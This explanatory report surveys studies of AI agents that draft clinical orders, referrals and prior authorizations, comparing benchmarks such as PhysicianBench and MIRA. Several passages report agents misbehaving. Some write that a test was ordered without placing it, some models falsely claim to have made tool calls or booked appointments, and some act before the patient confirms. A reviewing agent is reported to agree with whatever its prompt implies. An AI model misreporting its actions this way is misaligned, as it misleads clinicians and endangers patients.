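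Cohen and colleagues then altered about a fifth of each transcript to imitate problems in real consultations:

| Change to the transcript | Example | Order-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 70.1 |
| Misheard clinical terms | "Losartan" becomes "lorazepam" | 67.4 |
| Everyday language | "Order a lipid panel" becomes "run some bloodwork" | 52.2 |
| References to shared history | A drug and dose become "same as last time" | 54.0 |
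| Missing speech | Whole statements disappear | 51.3 |

Doctors use everyday phrases like "a scan" because the patient has to understand them, but these phrases leave out details that the software needs to draft an order.

### Mishearing, accents and interpreters

Misheard terms lowered scores by less than three points in that table, but an average can hide how dangerous a single error is, such as confusing losartan, a blood pressure drug, with lorazepam, a sedative. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, added background noise to 272 simulated consultations and passed the transcripts to a language model. Mild ambient noise raised the share of misheard words by only 0.71 percentage points, yet the share of unsafe outputs, as judged by another model, doubled from 13.6% to 27.2%. In one example, pain that had lasted "two hours" became "two days". In another, the software dropped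 the "don't" when a patient said he didn't see a rash.

Background voices did more damage. When Jiang and colleagues added them at the same mild level, 66.9% of outputs were unsafe. Background speech can also cause errors in real clinics. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians who used a commercial note-drafting tool. In one case, a nurse came in to discuss another patient's chemotherapy orders, and the tool included the discussion in the note. If the tool also drafted orders, it could have drafted a chemotherapy order for the wrong patient, leaving the clinician to catch the mistake at sign-off.

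Clinicians in those interviews also linked errors in medical terms to accents and unclear audio. *MedWER* (2026) tested speech recognition on accented English with many drug names. The general-purpose models' error rates were 7.8 to 10.3 percentage points higher on medical words than overall. A model built for medical dictation almost closed that gap, but it got 42.8% of words wrong in ordinary consultations. A hospital should therefore test speech recognition on its own staff and patients, speaking as they normally do.

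Such evidence is scarce for many of the places that use these tools. In India, consultations may last about two minutes, mix languages within a sentence, and involve relatives who speak for the patient. Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*, found no large public benchmark of real Indian consultations. The four organisations they interviewed had each built private tests, so a hospital cannot compare their results.

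Interpreters add another step at which meaning can change. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, staged five consultations in English and Spanish with 20 deliberate interpreter errors. Two commercial AI scribes carried 11 and 12 of these errors into their notes. Errors in interpreting the patient's words reached the notes far more often (8 and 10 out of 10) than errors in interpreting the clinician's (3 and 2 out of 10).

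Two of the scripted errors show why reading the note may not reveal an interpreter's mistake. In one, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, but the interpreter asked the patient only about bright red blood. The patient answered no, and both tools recorded that the patient had denied black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. In the other, the clinician said to take a painkiller every six hours, but the interpreter said four. Both notes correctly recorded six, so nothing in the chart showed that the patient had heard the wrong instruction.

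### Plans that depend on a result

Conditional plans are easy to distort because they depend on a few short words that can get lost. Some of the clinicians Guo and colleagues interviewed said the tool turned a "possibly" into a definite statement, and they had to restore qualifiers and conditional plans by hand. This mistake misstates the doctor's thinking in a note, but an order that lost "maybe" and "if it doesn't settle" would request a scan the doctor had only suggested might be needed.

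When a detail is missing, the software can ask the doctor a question such as "Which scan, and after what result?" Cohen and colleagues tested this with up to five short questions per consultation. The order-matching score recovered from 52.2 to 65.2 for transcripts with everyday language and rose from 54.0 to 69.1 for those with references to shared history. These are best-case figures, because the simulated clinician who answered had the correct list of orders and did not tire of interruptions.

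Asking questions can also make a draft worse. On intact transcripts, asking five questions lowered the score slightly, from 70.5 to 69.1. In the researchers' separate tests on notes and billing codes from real visits, about 9% of questions made the result worse. Often the software asked about something already settled, got no new information and rewrote the draft anyway, introducing an error. Cohen and colleagues recommend leaving the draft unchanged when an answer adds nothing.

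## Ordering tests and medicines

An agent has to fill in every detail of an order, whether it starts from a doctor's words or from the chart, and it can get any detail wrong.

### What one order requires

Suppose an agent drafts two orders for the man with pneumonia during his hospital stay, one for a repeat potassium test and one for an antibiotic.

| Detail | What the agent must get right | A way to get it wrong |
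|---|---|---|
| Patient | The order goes into his chart | Another patient on the ward has the same surname |
| Indication | He needs the test or medicine now | A newer result already shows a normal potassium |
| Code | The exact test or drug in the hospital's catalogue | The agent selects potassium in urine |
| Specimen or dose | A fresh blood sample; the drug's dose, unit, route and frequency | The agent writes grams instead of milligrams |
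| Timing | The test happens within the hour | The sample waits for tomorrow's routine blood round |
| Duplicates | Nobody has ordered it already | The night doctor ordered the same test ten minutes ago |
| Allergies and other medicines | The antibiotic is safe for him | The agent picks trimethoprim, which can raise potassium |
| Kidney function | The dose suits his kidneys today | The agent uses last month's result |

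Ordinary software can prevent some of these errors. Ferber and colleagues restricted MIRA, their emergency department agent, to a list of 246 valid codes for blood tests, so it could not request a test that doesn't exist, though it could still pick the wrong one. Software is also better than a language model at arithmetic. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes an experiment in which purpose-built calculators cut wrong answers on clinical calculations from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based agents. But a calculator will return the wrong dose if the agent gives it last month's kidney result.

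Allergy checks need to cover related drugs as well as the one named in the record. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a patient with appendicitis and a recorded allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor. Their system, Decision2Care, first chose metronidazole with ceftriaxone. A separate check flagged ceftriaxone, which is related to cefaclor, and then flagged the replacement, cefazolin. The third choice, metronidazole with ciprofloxacin, passed. This worked because the allergy was on the patient's list rather than only in an old letter.

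When one patient has several orders, they also need to be ranked by priority. The man's heart tracing should not wait behind a routine cholesterol test. *CAREAgent* (2026), a paper on generating clinical orders, describes this ranking and the fine details of each order as core challenges that earlier research generally neglected.

Whether a test or medicine is indicated depends on the whole patient, so a catalogue or calculator can't determine it. To test whether agents judge this correctly, researchers have to give them whole cases.

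### From single orders to whole cases

The main early test was MedAgentBench, a Stanford benchmark with 100 virtual patients and 300 tasks written by clinicians. The best model in the original 2025 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed about 70% of the tasks. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these tasks take a single step, such as retrieving one lab value or placing one order. A high score therefore shows that an agent can place an order it has been told to place, but it is little evidence that the agent can work out which order a patient needs.

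In May 2026, Liu and colleagues released PhysicianBench, a set of 100 tasks for AI agents based on real e-consults at Stanford. The tasks cover 21 specialties, and 11 physicians reviewed them. Each task runs on its own FHIR server, which holds the altered and de-identified record of a real patient. The agent might have to review a patient's hormone treatment, adjust the dose, order blood tests and write a plan. It has 14 tools for searching the chart, creating orders and appointments, sending messages and saving notes, and a task takes 27 tool calls on average.

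The tasks contain 670 checkpoints in total. A script checks some of them by querying the server afterwards, for example to confirm that the agent created a prescription with the right drug, dose and frequency. A language model checks others by grading the agent's reasoning or its note against a list of required points. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint in it.

Liu and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. They report the share of tasks completed in a single attempt (pass@1) and the share completed in all three (pass^3).

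| Model | One attempt (pass@1) | At least one of three | All three (pass^3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 57.4% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 41.5% | 18.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (best open model) | 18.7% | 27.9% | 6.0% |

GPT-5.5 completed 28.0% of the tasks three times in a row. If it had the same 46.3% chance of success on every task, that figure would be only about 10%, so it reliably solves some tasks and reliably fails others. On roughly 29% of tasks, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others with the same patient and instruction. A hospital that tried each task once could not tell which successes would be repeated.

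On average across the 12 models, clinical reasoning accounted for 50.4% of the failed checkpoints, action execution (creating the right orders) for 18.8%, documentation for 18.4% and data retrieval for 12.4%. Liu and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found that both tended to have the right idea but leave out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Neither model often reached a plainly wrong conclusion.

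GPT-5.5 did better partly because it searched more thoroughly, averaging 41.9 tool calls per task against 25.2 for Claude Opus 4.6. It also tended to report the chart accurately, while Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes contradicted it. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 said one patient was not taking a type of stomach acid drug when the record listed pantoprazole, which is one. An agent that made this mistake before prescribing could easily order a duplicate.

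The benchmark is a weak test of allergy checking. FHIR stores allergies in a separate resource that none of the 14 tools searches, so an agent can find an allergy only if it appears in the problem list or a note.

### Orders that exist only in the note

In most of the action failures in those two models, the note described the right step but the record contained no matching order. Liu and colleagues call this an output gap.

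Recording a test as ordered without ordering it could be worse than forgetting the order altogether. If an agent writes "repeat potassium requested" in a patient's chart but never sends the request, the evening doctor may read the note and wait for a result. Without the note, she might have ordered the test herself. The laboratory cannot follow up on the missing sample because it never received a request.

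Liu and colleagues describe one failed run in detail. The patient was a 69-year-old woman whose body made too little cortisol, a hormone that helps to maintain blood pressure. A note in her chart listed the secondary form of the condition, which in her case came from long-term steroid eye drops and opioids. Claude Opus 4.6 found the note and called it "very informative", but then wrote that she had the primary form, Addison's disease, and recommended fludrocortisone. She did not need the drug, and it could have raised her blood pressure and lowered her potassium.

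They also count a missing cardiology referral in this run as an output gap, and describe it as urgent. But the agent planned to refer her only if her blood pressure remained poorly controlled after four to six weeks, so it was arguably right not to create the referral that day. The plan still needed a reminder for someone to check her blood pressure in a month. A simple count of missing orders can therefore overstate or understate the faults in a conditional plan.

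The clear-cut cases should be easy to catch. Software can look for a matching order whenever one is mentioned in a note, and warn the doctor if it finds none. A hospital could also have the software fill in the "orders placed" part of the note directly from the record, rather than relying on the model's description of its own actions.

### Newer models

In November 2026, *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) reran PhysicianBench on newer models as part of a wider comparison of medical AI. These are the results for the ten models that ranked highest overall in that comparison.

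| Model | Tasks completed (pass@1) | Action checkpoints failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 53% | 15.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47% | 26.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46% | 19.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 41% | 25.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 19.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 33% | 22.3% |

The best current score is 62%, up from 46.3% six months earlier. Each model tried each task only once, so there is no new figure for reliability over three attempts. With 100 tasks, a score of 62% is compatible with a true rate of about 52% to 71%, and the order of the top few models could easily be due to chance.

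The rerun changes the conclusion about where agents fail. About half of the failures were again in reasoning, but more than half of the checkpoints test reasoning, so this would happen even if every type of checkpoint were equally hard. The failure rate within each type is more informative.

| Type of checkpoint | Number | Median failure rate, ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Action execution | 112 | 17.4% |
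| Documentation | 99 | 14.6% |
| Clinical reasoning | 356 | 12.8% |
| Data retrieval | 103 | 4.9% |

By this measure, placing the right orders is the hardest part of the job for current models and finding the data is the easiest. GPT-6 Astra had the highest reasoning score of the 22 models compared and failed only 1.9% of the retrieval checkpoints here, but it failed 19.6% of those that required an action. A hospital that chose its ordering agent by how well the model reasons about written cases might choose badly.

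Claude Fable 5.1 had the lowest action failure rate of the ten but still failed 12 of 112 checkpoints. *InclusionMed* does not report how many of these failures were output gaps and how many were wrong orders. The difference would matter to a hospital because a doctor reviewing drafts can see a wrong order but has to notice a missing one herself.

### MIRA in a simulated emergency department

MIRA's results look much better. Ferber and colleagues tested it on 574 emergency cases from a Boston hospital. Each patient had one of eight conditions: appendicitis, pancreatitis, pneumonia, a urinary tract infection, pancreatic cancer, a blood clot in the lung, an inflamed gallbladder, or inflamed pouches in the bowel wall.

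MIRA starts with the patient's main symptom. It questions a simulated patient and uses 11 tools to request examination findings, order tests and scans, prescribe medicines, schedule procedures and admit the patient. The tools offer more than 85,000 options, though over 80,000 of these are codes for surgery and other procedures. When MIRA orders a test, the simulated record returns the real patient's result from the first 24 hours.

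MIRA reached the right diagnosis in 88.9% of the 574 cases. For the main comparison, four board-certified physicians worked through 311 of the cases with the same simulated patient and choice of tests. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of these correctly and the physicians 78.1%. A second group of six physicians, four of them still in training, scored 71.1%.

Part of MIRA's lead in accuracy may come from ordering more blood tests. It requested 51.1% of the blood tests that each patient had received, while the board-certified physicians requested 28.3%. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), says the extra information could itself explain the higher accuracy.

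Results for pancreatitis support this objection. MIRA had its largest lead on that condition, 95.2% against 78.6%. Doctors usually confirm pancreatitis with a blood test for lipase or amylase, two pancreatic enzymes. When Bao and colleagues withheld those two results from their own system, its accuracy on 37 pancreatitis cases fell by 54.1 percentage points. A physician who didn't order a lipase test would probably have been less accurate too.

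The study's interface may have discouraged physicians from ordering more tests. Most hospitals let a doctor order a panel of common blood tests with one click. Ferber and colleagues left panels out to make the task harder for the agent, so the physicians had to tick each test separately, which is tedious for a person but adds almost no work for a language model.

More blood tests did not mean more scans. The physicians requested slightly more imaging than MIRA did. To compare ordering overall, Ferber and colleagues used a distance between the tests requested (R) and the tests in the real record (D):

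distance = 1 − (tests in both) ÷ (tests in both + 2 × tests only in R + tests only in D)

A distance of 0 means the orders match the real record perfectly, and an unnecessary test counts twice as much as a missing one. MIRA was closer to the real record than the board-certified physicians were, with a distance of 0.607 versus 0.784 for blood tests and 0.508 versus 0.628 for imaging.

This measure assumes that the hospital ordered the right tests, so if the hospital over-ordered, an agent scores better by doing the same. For a patient with 36 blood values on record, an agent that requests 18 of them plus two others gets a distance of 0.55. A doctor who requests only 10, all of them on record, gets a worse distance of 0.72, even if those 10 were all the patient needed.

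### How safe MIRA's prescriptions were

A board-certified physician reviewed the medicines MIRA ordered for 56 patients and found no severe drug interactions, no doses unsuited to the patient's kidney function, no conflicts with recorded allergies and no unsafe opioid prescriptions. The physician found three duplications and considered them all clinically reasonable, though the dosing instructions could have been clearer.

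These are good results from a small sample. Even with no problems found in 56 patients, the true rate of any one problem could still be about 5%. The reviewer could also rate a prescription "likely safe" when the record contained nothing against it, so the result depends partly on how complete the record was.

The details of the prescriptions were less reliable. Of 468 prescriptions for these patients, including the medicines they already took at home, 11 had the wrong numerical dose, 8 the wrong unit and 15 the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein. Each type of error affected only 2 to 3% of prescriptions, but the patients averaged more than eight prescriptions each, so a doctor checking MIRA's drafts would regularly find such errors.

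### The limits of the MIRA study

The simulation was easier than an emergency department in several ways. The cases came from a finished record, and the team excluded those that lacked information essential to the diagnosis. Standard tests can usually identify each of the eight conditions. Topol also notes in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* that the system was text-only, so it could not see how ill a patient looked or hear how they sounded. MIRA ran on GPT-4o, which is long out of date.

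The comparison with physicians is also weak. Each of the four board-certified physicians worked on a different quarter of the cases, so one who was hurried or unused to the software could have lowered the group's score noticeably. They worked at a German university hospital, and the records came from an American one. GPT-4o may also have seen some of the material in training, since the cases come from a research database that many published papers have used. Ferber and colleagues consider this unlikely because access to the data requires registration.

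Newer models have since raised the diagnostic score. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026) adapted MIRA to run on a hospital's own servers. In November, Bao and colleagues tested this version with Claude Sonnet 5 on 546 admissions covering 12 diseases. Its average accuracy was 91.7%, but it reached only 53.3% on the 21 pneumonia cases.

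The same study suggests that better diagnosis does not guarantee better orders. Bao and colleagues compared drug orders with treatment guidelines in 355 cases that the systems had diagnosed correctly. A language model judged that 79.7% of the Claude Sonnet 5 agent's decisions followed the guidelines, compared with 81.4% for the treatment that the hospital's doctors had documented on the first day and 88.2% for Decision2Care. Decision2Care assigns a probability to each option on a fixed menu, rather than writing free text, and orders a test if the probability reaches 0.5.

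### Why the two tests give such different impressions

Most of the difference between MIRA's 87.8% and PhysicianBench's 62% comes from what each evaluation counts, so either figure alone would give a misleading picture of how close agents are to being ready to order tests.

MIRA's headline figure counts diagnoses, so a case still counts as a success if MIRA recognises appendicitis and then prescribes an antibiotic at the wrong dose. PhysicianBench would fail that case, because one failed checkpoint fails the whole task. This strict score doesn't show how much the agents get right. In the November rerun, the ten models together failed 912 of 6,700 checkpoints, a pass rate of 86.4%, which is almost the same as MIRA's diagnostic accuracy, but the median model completed only 50% of the tasks. KlinikeBench's strict scoring produced a similar gap between diagnosis and the full task.

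The cases differ too. Each of MIRA's patients had one of eight common conditions, and the right answer was usually a single disease. PhysicianBench draws on questions that primary care doctors found hard enough to send to a specialist, and many are about managing a disease the patient is already known to have.

A model's diagnostic accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of test cases. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run on modest local hardware, on two sets of simulated consultations. It diagnosed 84.0% of cases correctly on the MIRA-v2 set, which covers seven common acute conditions, but only 48.2% on a set from many specialties. Because such a small model can score 84% on the acute cases, a high score there is weak evidence that an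 agent could handle the full range of patients a hospital sees.

PhysicianBench is the better guide to whether a hospital can leave an agent to finish an ordering task, and MIRA is better evidence that an agent can choose sensible tests for a common emergency. Neither score measures the rate of harm, because a failed checkpoint counts the same whether it is a missing line in a note or a dangerous drug.

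### Too many tests and too few

An agent can order every test correctly and still order too many. Laboratories usually set the normal range for a test so that 95% of healthy people fall inside it, which means that 5% of healthy people get an abnormal result. If a healthy person has n independent tests, the chance of at least one abnormal result is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each blood test gives an abnormal result in 5% of healthy people, and the tests are independent, a healthy person has about a 40% chance of at least one abnormal result from 10 tests and a 60% chance from 18. The board-certified physicians requested roughly 10 recorded blood values per patient, and MIRA requested roughly 18. Real blood tests are partly related to one another, so these percentages are only a guide. But each unexpected result may lead to a repeat sample, then a scan, and then a second scan to investigate something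 harmless that the first one found.

The direct expense and harm of a test depend on its type. Laboratories can often measure several more substances in blood they already have, at little expense and without taking another sample. Ferber and colleagues make this point in MIRA's defence, since most of its extra tests were of this kind. But drawing blood several times a day can make a frail patient anaemic. Follow-up tests may also cost far more than the original one.

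Blood cultures show how an unnecessary test can cause harm. A nurse puts blood into bottles, and the laboratory checks whether bacteria grow. *Predicting Bacteremia in Emergency Departments* (Marshall, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 10% of cultures find a true infection. Bacteria from the patient's skin can contaminate the bottle and produce a false positive. *Implementation of a blood culture algorithm in emergency department patients* (Seidelman, Theophanous and colleagues, 2023) associates liberal ordering with longer hospital stays, excess antibiotics and unnecessary procedures.

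Benchmarks can encourage over-ordering. The scripts that Liu and colleagues describe check that a required order exists, so an agent could pass them while ordering tests the patient does not need. Scoring against guidelines has a similar weakness. Decision2Care recommended surgery for all 147 patients whose appendicitis it recognised, although the hospital recorded the operation for only 92.5% of them. Topol warns that following guidelines very closely is not always good, because guidelines cannot account for each patient's needs, fears and previous experiences.

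MIRA's admission decisions were also cautious. In 80 constructed cases of pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung, a modified version admitted every patient who needed a bed, as well as 30% of the clot patients who could have gone home. Admitting those patients may be a reasonable precaution for each individual, but a full hospital would have to find the extra beds.

Under-ordering is harder to detect than over-ordering, because a test that nobody orders produces no result to question. Reducing one error also tends to increase the other. An agent instructed to avoid unnecessary tests may skip some necessary ones, so the hospital has to measure both errors.

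### Asking an agent to judge an order

A second agent could review each order as a safeguard. Rodriguez-Nava, Keyes and colleagues (2026), in *Using Secure Artificial Intelligence Agents Integrated within the Electronic Medical Record*, tested this on real charts at Stanford in 2025. An infectious disease clinician had already reviewed 105 blood culture orders from the previous year, using a published set of rules adapted to the hospital. The researchers gave agents structured criteria for an appropriate culture and told them not to assume anything the chart did not document. They compared the agents' verdicts with the clinician's, excluding orders the clinician had labelled "maybe appropriate".

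The agents approved most of the appropriate cultures, but also many that the clinician had judged inappropriate. Rodriguez-Nava and colleagues found that the agents' decisions depended on the wording of the instructions, their tendency to agree with whatever the prompt implied, and particular words in the chart that seemed to trigger approval.

An agent with this bias would make a poor check on over-ordering because it would approve many of the bad orders along with the good ones. The study is small, it relies on one clinician's judgement, and the agents reviewed old orders but placed none. Even so, a hospital that plans to use one agent to check another should first test the checker on orders it ought to reject.

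### The missing evidence from real patients

There seems to be no published prospective study of agents drafting orders for real patients, even though commercial products already do this. Such a study would follow each patient from the draft onward and record what the clinician changed, which tests the agent left out and what happened to the patient. Bao and colleagues, whose own evaluation used old records, say prospective studies are still needed to show how clinicians use such an agent, how much the review costs and whether patients benefit.

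The closest evidence comes from systems that only give advice. OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics, have used an assistant that makes suggestions to clinicians in live primary care. Google's AMIE, a conversational system, matched or beat primary care doctors at planning treatment in simulated visits. But doctors produced more practical and cost-effective plans than AMIE in an earlier study with real patients, according to Xing in the Science Media Centre Spain commentary.

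## Writing, sending and following up referrals

A failed referral can be harder to notice than a failed test order. When a doctor makes a referral, they pass on the question and part of the responsibility for the patient, and a wait of several weeks is then normal. During that time, a referral that never arrived looks the same as one still in the queue.

### How often referrals fail without AI

Many referrals are not completed even when people handle every step. *No Roadblocks*, a study of mobile primary care clinics, found that 67.6% of 1,475 referrals from one programme were completed. Another 26.8% were approved but not completed, 2.0% were awaiting review, and 3.6% were cancelled or rejected. Some of the approved patients may still have had appointments to come. People who rely on a mobile clinic may also find it harder than most to reach a specialist, so the completion rate in a large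 hospital could be quite different.

Even after a patient sees a specialist, the specialist's advice may not reach the referring clinician. *Improving the Effectiveness of Electronic Health Record-Based Referral Processes*, a set of recommendations from 2012, cites studies in which specialists gave no feedback on 15 to 45% of referrals. *Identifying Telemedicine Services to Improve Access to Specialty Care for the Underserved* reports that staff in San Francisco's public clinics said they had no efficient way to find out that a patient had missed a specialist appointment, and some kept track in a spreadsheet or on paper.

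These figures are old or local, but they suggest that an agent could make mistakes and still improve on current practice. A hospital can show this only if it measures its own completion rate before installing the agent.

### Eight steps, and how each can go wrong

The man with pneumonia needs a kidney specialist because his kidney function has not recovered. An agent could help at every step of his referral.

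| Step | What an agent can do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to refer | Notice that his kidney function is still low | It refers a patient his family doctor could manage, or misses one who needs a specialist |
| Specialty and urgency | Choose the kidney clinic and propose a time limit | It marks the referral routine because his potassium is now normal |
| The question | Ask why his kidneys have not recovered and whether he can restart ramipril | It writes "please see and advise" |
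| The data | Attach earlier results, urine tests and medicines | It leaves out the urine test |
| Triage by the clinic | Sort referrals and request missing tests | It ranks him by the first line of the letter |
| Booking | Offer him a time and confirm it | It reports a booking that does not exist |
| The reply | Summarise the specialist's letter | It files the letter and alerts nobody |
| Acting on the reply | Draft the orders the specialist advised | It drafts the new medicine but not the blood test to monitor it |

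The right number of referrals is hard to define. *Quality of Referral Letters Written by Family Physicians to Otologists* cites research in which the American referral rate rose from 4.8% to 9.3% between 1999 and 2009. The paper argues that under-referral is a bigger problem than over-referral, and that the rate alone is a poor measure of quality. If an agent doubled the number of referrals, the count would therefore not show whether it was helping patients or wasting specialists' time.

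The most dangerous referral letter may be one that reads well but omits an important finding. Suppose the agent writes that a 72-year-old man has reduced kidney function after pneumonia, and that his potassium reached 6.1 on ramipril but is now normal. All of this is true, but the agent left out that his urine test showed blood and protein. Together with a rapid loss of kidney function, those findings can mean inflammation of the kidneys' filters, which can cause permanent damage within weeks. A nurse sorting the clinic's referrals would reasonably offer him a routine appointment in three months, and nothing in the letter would prompt her to ask about his urine.

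Agents also make mistakes when booking appointments. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of patient-facing agents, found that agents sometimes acted before the patient had confirmed, or booked a video call for someone who had asked for a phone visit. Two weaker Qwen models also claimed to have completed tool calls that they never made. If an agent falsely claims to have booked an appointment, a patient who believes it will not call to arrange one. The hospital can catch this by checking the scheduling system for the booking, just as it can check the record for an order mentioned in a note.

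Most referral tracking doesn't need a language model. An ordinary timer can warn the referring doctor if the clinic has not accepted a referral within three days, or if no reply has arrived a week after the appointment. The 2012 recommendations already included referral tracking and automatic notices when a referral's status changes. A language model is more useful once the reply arrives, because advice such as "repeat bloods in two weeks and stop ramipril if worse" comes as free text. Someone must still be responsible for following up that advice, as with a pending test result.

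### Can a model write the specialist's questions?

Hospitals use templates to prevent omissions like the missing urine test. A template lists what a specialist needs to know about a particular problem. Templates matter most for e-consults, because the specialist cannot ask the patient anything. At Stanford, whose e-consults also supplied the cases for PhysicianBench, specialists write the templates, and keeping them up to date takes a lot of work.

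*Asking the Right Questions* (McCoy, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write these templates. The researchers took 145 templates that Stanford's e-consult team already used, covering 20 specialties, and used 20 of the templates to tune the instructions for six models. For each of the other 125, a model received only the specialty and the name of the condition. OpenAI's o3 then judged whether each item in the specialists' template had an equivalent in the model's version.

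Of the models that wrote templates, o3 covered the most items from the specialists' versions (92.2%), but its templates contained 2.58 times as many items as the specialists' did. Each model then ranked the items in its own templates by importance, and the researchers kept only the top-ranked ones, up to the number in the specialists' version. Coverage fell from 92.2% to 60.4% for o3 and from 78.2% to 69.5% for Kimi K2, an open model.

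o3 could list nearly everything a specialist might want but was much worse at choosing what mattered most. In a referral, that weakness could leave the urine result on the second page. Coverage also varied by specialty, from 97.4% in kidney medicine to 61.5% in psychiatry, where the patient's story matters more than laboratory values.

Stanford's original templates may be too short to be a fair standard, though. McCoy and colleagues also had o3 write templates for 20 new topics, and doctors judged 73.1% of the items necessary. That came to 18 necessary items per template, while Stanford's templates averaged 8 items. Stanford's specialists may have left out useful questions, or doctors may tend to call a listed item necessary even if they would never have asked for it.

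Newer models may well prioritise better. But the study covered only the list of questions, not whether an agent can answer them correctly from a chart or whether specialists then give better advice. For now, it supports only having a model draft a template and a specialist cut it down to what she would read.

### Sorting incoming referrals and incidental findings

Direct evidence on agents that triage referral letters is scarce, so hospitals have to rely on evidence from similar tasks. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) tested models that sort patients' messages into four levels of action. It treats under-triage of urgent cases as typically worse than over-triage, so a single accuracy figure would not show how often the worse error occurs. It also examined whether a clinic could skip human review when two models agreed.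 Agreement was more reliable for some categories than others, so the paper advises against accepting it automatically.

The order of information in a referral letter may also affect how an agent ranks it. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models doing triage in stages rely heavily on the patient's main complaint and make poor use of later information. If the same happens with letters, a referral that opens with "reduced kidney function after pneumonia" could get a routine slot even if the urine result appears further down. A hospital can test for this by moving the decisive fact to different places in old referral letters and checking whether the agent's ranking changes.

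Follow-up advised in scan reports is another kind of referral that is easily lost. The X-ray that confirmed the man's pneumonia might also show a small lump in his lung, and the last line of the report might advise a CT scan in three months. The lump is an incidental finding, meaning one that nobody was looking for. By the time the CT scan is due, he will be at home and the ward team will have other patients. An agent could search every report for such advice and draft the follow-up. Epic's scheduling tool for chest X-ray reports is an early version of this.

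*ConfTriage* (2026) addresses a narrower problem, estimating whether a lump in the lung is cancerous. A language model assesses a written description of the lump and passes uncertain cases to a specialised imaging model. It handled 76.5% of cases on its own. This could help set the urgency of a referral, but the patient also has to get the scan. No published study seems to have measured whether agents increase the number of patients who do.

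### Agents that work through the screen

In the United States, insurers often have to approve a scan or specialist visit in advance, a step called prior authorization. Staff copy details from the patient's record into the insurer's website or fax them, because many of these systems offer no structured interface. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Prior authorizations, patient check-ins*, agents at MUSC Health in South Carolina completed 40% of its prior authorizations without human involvement in 2025, cutting work that often took 30 minutes to about one minute. The 40% figure doesn't measure how often the agents got it right.

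A computer-use agent does this kind of work through the screen. The software around the model supplies a screenshot, the model responds with an action such as a click or some text to type, and a new screenshot shows the result. Ordinary software can check a FHIR request before carrying it out, because the request contains the patient's number and a code for the service. But a click contains only a position on the screen, and its effect depends on whose chart is open.

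*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in April on simulated versions of a record system, two insurers' portals and a fax service. The 135 tasks covered prior authorizations, appeals against refused claims and orders for medical equipment. An agent had to complete every part of a task to pass it. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, passing 36.3% of all tasks and 38.3% of the prior authorizations.

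Its results by type of step are more useful to a hospital. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 96.5% of the checks on finding information but only 70.7% of those on final actions, such as submitting a form, sending a fax or clearing a referral. A referral that fails at this point is easy to overlook because all the earlier work has been done. Agents also tended to avoid downloading and uploading files, so supporting documents never reached the insurer, and they lost details they had not written down from earlier screens.

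Training a model on the software helps. Bedi and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5, an open model, on 100 of the tasks, and its success rate on the other 35 rose by 23 percentage points to 40%. Such gains may not last, because insurers change their websites and rules.

*MedUIGym* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM-5.3-Flash on 601 tasks twice, once through structured tools and once through the screen of a simulated record system. With the screen, the model's average score fell from 64.7 to 44.7 on tasks from one group of sources and from 69.3 to 43.5 on the rest. But on MedAgentBench, the early Stanford test of mostly single-step tasks, its success rate rose from 53.3% to 80.0%.

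Another AI model reviewed the recordings and reported errors in using the screen in 156 of the 601 tasks. In 98 of those tasks, the agent acted on the wrong control or the wrong record. In one case, it searched for a patient's full contraceptive history while a date filter from an earlier search was still active, then cleared the filter but never repeated the search. For the man with pneumonia, a forgotten filter could hide the normal kidney results from two years ago that would show the specialist the damage is recent.

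Researchers usually run these tests on imitations of hospital software because the real software is proprietary and contains private data. *Screen2Bench* (Maheshwari, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that builds imitations from screen recordings, but a recording doesn't show the rules behind what happened on the screen. HealthAdminBench also leaves out login checks and sessions that expire. A hospital would need to know what happens to a half-completed referral when the insurer's website logs the agent out.

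In November 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) announced work with Cigna Healthcare, CVS Health and the healthcare AI companies Abridge and Ambience on uses that include referrals and authorization requests. *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT for Healthcare* (Pennic, 2026) gives results for GPT-6 Astra on 325 simulated tasks from a clinician's in-basket. Reviewers rated 99% of its actions clinically safe, and physicians rated its work very or extremely helpful in 93% of 646 assessments.

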